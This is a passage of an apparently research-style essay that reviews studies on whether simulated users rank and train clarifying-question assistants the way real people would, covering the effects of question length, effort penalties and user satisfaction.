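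Suppose two systems export charts. The first asks "Can you provide more details?" and exports a print file only if the reply mentions the print shop. If a fraction $c$ of users mention it, the system's average utility is $0.75 + 0.25c$. The second asks "Is it for professional printing?" but exports an image by mistake one time in five when the answer is yes, so its average utility is 0.95 with users who answer truthfully. With a simulator that always mentions the print shop, the first system scores 1 and ranks above the second. If only a fifth of real users mention it, the first system scores 0.80 and ranks below the second. The simulator ranks the wrong system first whenever it mentions the print shop more than 80% of the time and real users mention it less than 80% of the time.

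Neither τ-bench study can show how often this happens, because each had people talk to only one agent. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* also tested five simulators with a second agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but ranked the simulators by how human they seem. Only GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini changed places in that ranking when the agent changed. This doesn't show that the simulators would rank the two agents as people would.

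SimulatorArena offers more encouraging evidence. Dou and colleagues collected 909 conversations in which people worked with AI assistants on maths tutoring or document writing. Simulators given a profile of the user, with details such as background and message style, rated assistants much as people did, with a rank correlation that reached 0.7 on both tasks. If both sets of ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.7 means that people and simulators would put about three out of four pairs in the same order. That level of agreement is useful for telling a strong assistant from a weak one but far too low for distinguishing two of similar quality.

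Profiles helped here, while the persona prompt on τ-bench and the detailed personas in the chatbot study made simulators less realistic in several respects, possibly because the profiles described differences between users, while the persona prompt gave every customer the same instruction to hesitate and complain. The studies also measured different things, and agreement on ratings may improve even if the messages become no more lifelike.

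The 451-person study recommends using simulators to compare many agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers each subject and includes both easy and hard ones. Researchers would then report whether the agents' ranking stayed the same. For clarifying questions, the human check would need to include systems that ask differently, such as one that asks broad questions and one that asks narrow ones, since a talkative simulator is most likely to get that comparison wrong.

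## Whether simulators reward questions that people find useless or tiring

Broad and narrow questions are one pair that a simulator can rank wrongly. A common worry is that simulators also favour questions that people can't answer or would soon tire of answering. The argument has three premises:

1. A simulated user pays nothing to answer, and it seldom leaves.
2. It holds a complete specification, so it can answer questions that many people can't.
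3. The score counts what the answers bring, not what they cost.

A simulator that can answer every question without effort gives high scores to tiring or unanswerable questions. Suppose an answer is worth $V$, a share $s$ of people can give it, and each person spends effort $c$ on the question. The question is then worth roughly $sV - c$ to people, but the simulator sets $s$ to 1 and $c$ to 0, so it scores the question at $V$.

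That doesn't confirm the worry, because ignoring the effort a question takes is different from rewarding it. The table compares three questions about the chart, using invented effort figures. The form asks for the destination, size, resolution, background and deadline. Getting the background right adds 0.05 to the value.

| Question | Share who can answer | Effort | Simulated score | Worth to people |
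|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it for professional printing?" | All | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| "Does the destination need CMYK colour?" | Half | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.105 |
| The five-part form | All | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

As before, the CMYK question only ties with the printing question in simulation. The form scores highest because it elicits slightly more information, and it also happens to be tiring. The criticism that simulators favour tiring questions therefore needs a fourth premise, that the most informative questions also tend to take the most effort to answer. This matters most in training, where a system tries many questions and learns to repeat those that scored best.

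### Patience limits, refusals and prices

A patience limit on the number of questions, the obvious reply to the first premise, encourages bundling and so makes the form more attractive. A simulated user with a fixed limit also never leaves because of a particular question, whereas a person who receives the form may close the window.

Rules that make the simulator say "I do not know" address only part of the second premise, because they have no effect when the specification contains a fact that the person wouldn't know. CLARITI's training for answerability has the same gap. But the premise is sometimes true of people too, since someone copying a picture in front of them can answer almost any question about what it shows.

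The best reply to the third premise is to subtract a penalty for effort from the score. If the penalty equals the true $c$, tiring questions lose their advantage. But a penalty per question or per word only roughly approximates the true $c$, and no penalty for effort corrects $s$.

### Questions that help people decide

A simulator can also make the opposite error and give no credit to a question that helps a person form a preference. Suppose the chart's owner hasn't considered what colleagues will do with it. The question "Will anyone need to change the numbers later?" might make the owner realise that an editable spreadsheet would be better than an image. A simulated user whose specification contains only "for an email" can't form a new preference this way, so it answers no or says it has no preference, and the program that checks the file still requires an image.

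The value-of-information formula has the same limitation, because it assumes the user's intent exists before the question and doesn't change. Even the simulated user in *DiscoverLLM* can discover only wishes that a finished piece of work already contains.

Both the main argument and this opposite error are inferences from how simulators work. Tests on people are needed to show whether simulators make either error in practice.

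### Training with no price on effort

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant under almost exactly the conditions the argument describes. The assistant has to write a description from which an image generator can reproduce a photograph. The team started with people's detailed descriptions of photographs, and a language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, split each one into single facts. The team then hid between 1 and 15 of these facts, choosing important ones more often, and the model rewrote the rest as a short request. For example, one request mentions a yellow caution sign on a pole but leaves out details such as the black horse and buggy on the sign and the blue sky behind it.

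The assistant, Qwen3-8B, asks its questions and then writes a full description. If $k$ details are hidden and $\chi_i$ is 1 when the final description contains detail $i$, the reward is

$$u_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\chi_i.$$

The reward does not penalise the number or length of the questions. In training, the assistant asked $k$ questions unless the user stopped first. It held 32 conversations about each request, and training favoured those that recovered more details than the group average.

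The simulated user sees the whole description but answers only what the assistant asked, in one or two short sentences. If a question covers several specific things, it answers the most relevant one. If a question is open-ended, it replies "Ask me about one specific thing." If the description doesn't contain the answer, it says it has no preference. This means an owner whose description doesn't mention their coloured paper would appear not to care about the background.

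One version of the user is patient and answers everything. The other is impatient, and the number of questions it will answer, $p$, comes from a random draw before the conversation:

$$\Pr(p \le b) = \left(\frac{b}{B}\right)^{1.5}.$$

$B$ is the maximum number of questions the assistant may ask. When $B = 4$, the user stops after one question 12.5% of the time, after two 22.9% and after three 29.6%, and answers all four 35.0% of the time. The draw doesn't depend on what the assistant asks, so a forty-word question is no more likely to make the user stop than a four-word one. Such a user can penalise an assistant for leaving an important question until too late, but not for asking a tiring one.

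The team tested the assistants on 78 new requests. With the patient user, the untrained assistant recovered 27.7% of the hidden details, and the assistant trained with that user recovered 78.2%. When they asked nothing, the two assistants recovered 14.8% and 13.6% respectively, so the improvement came from the conversation and not from better guessing.

The questions also became much longer. Both assistants had instructions to ask "one short clarifying question", but training added 21.9 to 36.8 words per question, depending on the version and the user. The simulated replies grew by 7.2 to 10.3 words. This is expected under the fourth premise, because longer questions that elicit more details earn a higher reward when the number of questions is limited but their length isn't penalized.

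Training with the impatient user made no clear difference. When tested with an impatient user, the assistant trained with one recovered 65.9% of the hidden details, while the assistant trained with the patient user recovered 69.1%. This may be because the reward counted every detail equally, so the assistant had little reason to ask about one before another.

When the assistants could decide when to stop asking questions, both trained versions asked too few on average, and their recovery fell by 7.2 to 13.3 points. The assistants weren't trained to decide when to stop, so this result isn't evidence that training on a simulator with no penalty for asking questions leads them to ask fewer.

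### What the simulator's replies revealed

A talkative simulator could have produced these gains by itself, so Pranav M R and colleagues had a model audit the simulator's replies to the two trained assistants.

| | Trained with patient user | Trained with impatient user |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden details per reply | 1.06 | 0.74 |
| Replies with two or more hidden details | 31% | 20% |
| Details the question asked for specifically | 18% | 15% |
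| Details the question asked for by topic | 81% | 83% |
| Details the simulator volunteered | 1% | 3% |
| Replies that deflected the question | 5% | 15% |

The simulator volunteered very little, which rules out the simplest explanation. But most of the details came from questions that named a topic, such as the background, without naming the property the simulator then described. The audit counts these details as requested, so it can't rule out that the assistant learned to ask questions just specific enough to avoid a deflection and broad enough to draw out more than one detail. Nearly a third of the replies to the patient-trained assistant contained at least two details, although the design called for one at a time.

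The team didn't audit the replies to the untrained assistant, so the table can't show how much of this breadth came from training. The auditor was also the same model that played the user, so both may misjudge what a question asked for in the same way.

### The same assistant with people

In a preregistered experiment, people then took the simulator's place. Each participant saw a photograph, wrote a prompt for it, and answered questions from either the untrained assistant or the one trained with the patient user. They could stop at any point, up to a limit of 15 questions. The system generated one image at the end. Each person did six rounds, three with each assistant, and expected a bonus that depended on how closely the images matched. (In the end, the team paid everyone the bonus.)

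The preregistered plan set a 30-minute threshold for excluding participants, apparently a minimum, since the median session lasted 52.9 minutes. The team relaxed the threshold to 25 minutes after deciding they had overestimated how long the task would take, and says the change affected only three people. The analysis includes 456 rounds from 76 of the 79 participants.

| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
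|---|---|---|
| Gain in similarity, description to reference text | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
| Gain in similarity, image to photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time | 533.7 seconds | 439.9 seconds |

The team measured similarity by turning texts and images into numerical vectors and comparing their directions. The gain is the improvement over the participant's first prompt. The trained assistant did better on all four measures, including two that compared text with images, whether or not the analysis adjusted for the number of questions. Conversation with either assistant lowered one of these measures, the similarity between the description and the photograph, but the trained assistant lowered it less. The gains are small in absolute terms, and the team did not ask people to judge which images were closer.

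Even so, these results are strong evidence against the idea that a simulator that doesn't penalize questions must train an assistant to ask useless ones. The trained assistant's advantage was significant on all four measures when people answered three to five questions, but not when they answered none or one, as one would expect if the questions produced the advantage.

The example questions suggest a reason. The untrained assistant asked questions such as "What time of year is this scene set?", which a photograph may not reveal, and participants sometimes replied with guesses such as "I think maybe gothic revival". The trained assistant more often asked what the background or foreground should include, and participants hedged less. Training against a full description apparently led the assistant to ask about things that descriptions of photographs contain, which in this task are also things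 a person can see. These examples are only suggestive, because a language model chose them and summarised the differences.

### Whether fewer questions meant less effort

The shorter rounds are weaker evidence about burden than they seem. In the team's regression, each answer added 46.2 seconds to a round. People gave the trained assistant 2.1 fewer answers, which would save about 97 seconds and so accounts for the whole 94-second difference in round length. At the same number of answers, round times for the two assistants differed by 2 seconds, with a standard error of 31 seconds.

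People may have done more work with the trained assistant even though the recorded times were equal. The trained assistant generated less than half as much text per round, mostly because it reasoned less before each question, so people presumably waited less. If the recorded times include that waiting, people may have spent the time saved reading longer questions and typing longer answers. For the same number of questions, exchanges with the trained assistant contained about 190 more words.

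Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that participants stopped sooner because they felt they had said enough, but the longer questions may instead have tired them out. The better images are more consistent with the first explanation, though a person can give the most useful details in three answers and still be tired of the exchange. The team recorded no ratings of effort and says that its measures do not show a lower mental load. It could have used the survey questions about effort and the number of clarifying questions from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*.

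The experiment also can't show whether leaving user effort unpenalized made the questions more tiring than they needed to be, because it compared the trained assistant only with an untrained model. That model, Qwen3-8B, asked poor questions, which raised recovery by only 13 points in simulation. An assistant trained another way might have beaten it just as easily, including one trained with the same simulator and a penalty for words. Isolating the effect of that penalty would have required a second trained assistant that differed in nothing else.

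The task does not test two other parts of the argument. Participants could see the photograph throughout, so they could answer nearly any sensible question about its contents, and they did not need to form a preference.

### Training with a price on words

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, included a cost in the reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to help people with documents, code and maths problems, using conversations with GPT-4o-mini as the user. For documents, the simulated user sees a finished article that represents what it wants. Its instructions tell it to minimise effort, begin with vague requests and occasionally make mistakes. To score a response, the team simulates up to two further turns and calculates

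$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \min(\lambda n, 1) + R_{\text{judge}}.$$

The first term measures success at the task, $n$ is the number of tokens that the user reads and writes, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per token. The last term is a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was.

This penalty is broader than the one RegretBench uses, because it includes what the user writes, but it stops growing at 1. In coding and maths, where $\lambda$ was 0.0005, it reaches 1 at 2,000 tokens. The best trained version averaged 2,370 tokens from the assistant alone in test conversations about maths, so a conversation of normal length could pass that limit, after which extra words add no penalty. In document writing, $\lambda$ was a fifth as high, so a 2,000-token conversation lost only 0.2.

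The judge's term can also encourage questions, because the team's rubric for interactivity gives its top mark to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions". A reward can therefore penalize words while rewarding questions. On a separate set of questions about written passages, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

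The team then had 201 people write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the original Llama, the same model with a prompt that encouraged questions, or the trained model. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original. People also spent 10.4% less time with the trained model than with the original, and 15.6% less than with the prompted version. By these figures, people took about 6% longer with the prompted version than with the original. One person complained that the prompted version asked "the same questions over and over".

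So an assistant can learn from simulated conversations to ask questions while wasting less of people's time than a prompted model does. The trained model still wasted some, as one participant said it had asked for information they had already given. The human test didn't include a model trained without the penalty for words, so it can't show that the penalty was responsible. Participants also had to continue for at least eight turns, even if they wanted to stop sooner, so the time saved partly reflects how quickly they got through the required turns.

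Simulators may also fail to reward questions that people find useful. One participant praised the trained assistant for "making you think of things you never thought of". A simulated user can't benefit in that way because its prompt already contains the finished article. The comment suggests that people value something the reward omits, though it doesn't show how often this happened or whether it improved the documents.

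### Changing only the simulator

Unlike these two tests, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) compared simulators. It trained copies of the same small assistant with different simulated users and kept the rest of the training the same. One simulator was a model prompted to act as a user. Another was the same model after further training on messages that real people had sent to a chatbot.

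Model judges gave the untrained assistant 68.5 out of 100 in conversations with the prompted simulator, and 88.5 after it had trained with that simulator. The team then had 283 people work on writing tasks with two assistants at a time and choose the better response at each turn. They preferred the trained assistant 50.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so the 20-point gain in simulation brought no measurable benefit to people.

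People preferred the assistant trained with the simulator based on real messages to the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and to the one trained with the prompted simulator 57.3% of the time. Yet the two trained assistants had scored almost the same in conversations with the prompted simulator (88.7 and 88.5). Their scores differed clearly in conversations with the simulator based on real messages (82.5 and 72.9).

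The result shows that an assistant can learn to score well with one kind of simulated user and be no better for people. A likely cause is that the prompted simulator was cooperative. It gave clear, well-organised replies, so the assistant had little practice with users who are vague or withhold information. The result doesn't concern clarifying questions in particular, because people judged whole responses. It also doesn't show that the prompted simulator rewarded tiring behaviour, since participants had to continue for at least five turns and didn't rate their effort.

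More realistic prompts helped somewhat. When model judges graded responses to a set of real requests, the assistant trained with the basic prompted simulator beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time. Starting the simulated conversations with real opening messages raised this to 59.9%, and adding descriptions of different personalities raised it to 61.3%. The assistant trained with the simulator that had learned from real messages reached 68.4%. Using a larger model to play the prompted user did not significantly improve the results.

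### Satisfied users who check less

Asking people whether they are satisfied may not be enough to show whether an assistant's questions helped. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested what else changes when an assistant asks questions. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. Each decision had three parts, each with a firm requirement and an open preference. For example, the lock had to be installed within a week, but the user could choose to install it themselves or have someone else do it.

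Half of the participants answered two questions about their preferences before they saw a recommendation, and the other half got a recommendation straight away. The recommendations came from paragraphs the team had prepared with language models, and they followed the preferences people had given. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke one firm requirement. For instance, a recommendation could suggest a lock that the person could install themselves, as they wanted, but that would take two weeks to arrive.

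| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt that the assistant understood their needs, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check, out of 7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Time reviewing the recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

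People who answered questions were more satisfied, checked less, and accepted more recommendations, both correct and faulty. They accepted correct recommendations 24 percentage points more often than faulty ones, compared with 22 points without questions, so the questions hardly changed how well people told good recommendations from bad ones.

Whether that is good depends on how often the assistant is wrong. The questions raised acceptance of correct recommendations by 15 points and of faulty ones by 13 points. If accepting a faulty recommendation does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the questions do more good than harm only when fewer than about 54% of recommendations are faulty. In the experiment two thirds were faulty, so by this measure the questions did slightly more harm than good. With an assistant that is wrong one time in ten, they would do much more good than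 harm. Satisfaction could rise in both cases, so measuring it would not show whether the questions helped.

People were more likely to miss an error when the assistant had asked about that part of the decision. They accepted 60% of the recommendations with such an error, compared with 43% when the error was in a part the assistant hadn't asked about. They also pointed out the error less often, in 23% of cases compared with 37%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes that part of the task feel settled. Alternatively, people may look less closely at a paragraph that matches their stated preference, or the questions may have made the options familiar and quicker to read. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

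The questions were useful in one respect, since requests to change a recommendation because of a personal preference fell from 19% to 11% of cases. Participants rated the usefulness of the questions at 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10, and their agreement that answering took extra effort averaged 2.8 out of 7. But each question offered two prepared options, and researchers had picked the best of three candidates, so the low effort ratings don't show that people would find the long questions an assistant may learn from a simulator as easy to answer. The participants also had no personal stake in the decisions, and people spending their own money may check more carefully.

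The experiment also gives a reason to be careful with time savings. Some of the savings Wu and colleagues recorded could have come from less careful reading of the drafts, and their measurements don't show whether they did. This doubt applies less to the image experiment, because participants saw only the finished image, after their part in the round was over.

### How far the charge holds

The claim that simulators reward questions people find useless or tiring is wrong as a generalization. The image experiment met all three of its premises, with a patient user, a complete description and a reward without a penalty term, and the resulting questions helped people. The claim is therefore wrong even if limited to scores without a penalty term. Adding one doesn't guarantee good questions, since the penalty can stop growing too soon and does nothing about questions that people can't answer.

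The criticism is more plausible for some combinations of simulator and task. In the image experiment, the person could see nearly everything that the simulated user knew. But someone exporting a chart for their manager doesn't have the manager's full instructions, so a simulator that has them would reward questions the person can't answer. None of these experiments tested people in that situation, so this half of the criticism is still an inference, though a fairly safe one.

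The evidence on tiring questions is more mixed. Training without a penalty on words made the questions longer, as the argument predicts, but people answered fewer of them and got better images. Researchers could fairly easily test whether the extra words were a burden. They could train two assistants with the same simulator, penalizing only one for the words that the user reads and writes, then let people stop whenever they like and rate their effort after each round. If the assistant trained without the penalty proved more tiring and produced no better images, the simulator would have rewarded effort that didn't help people.
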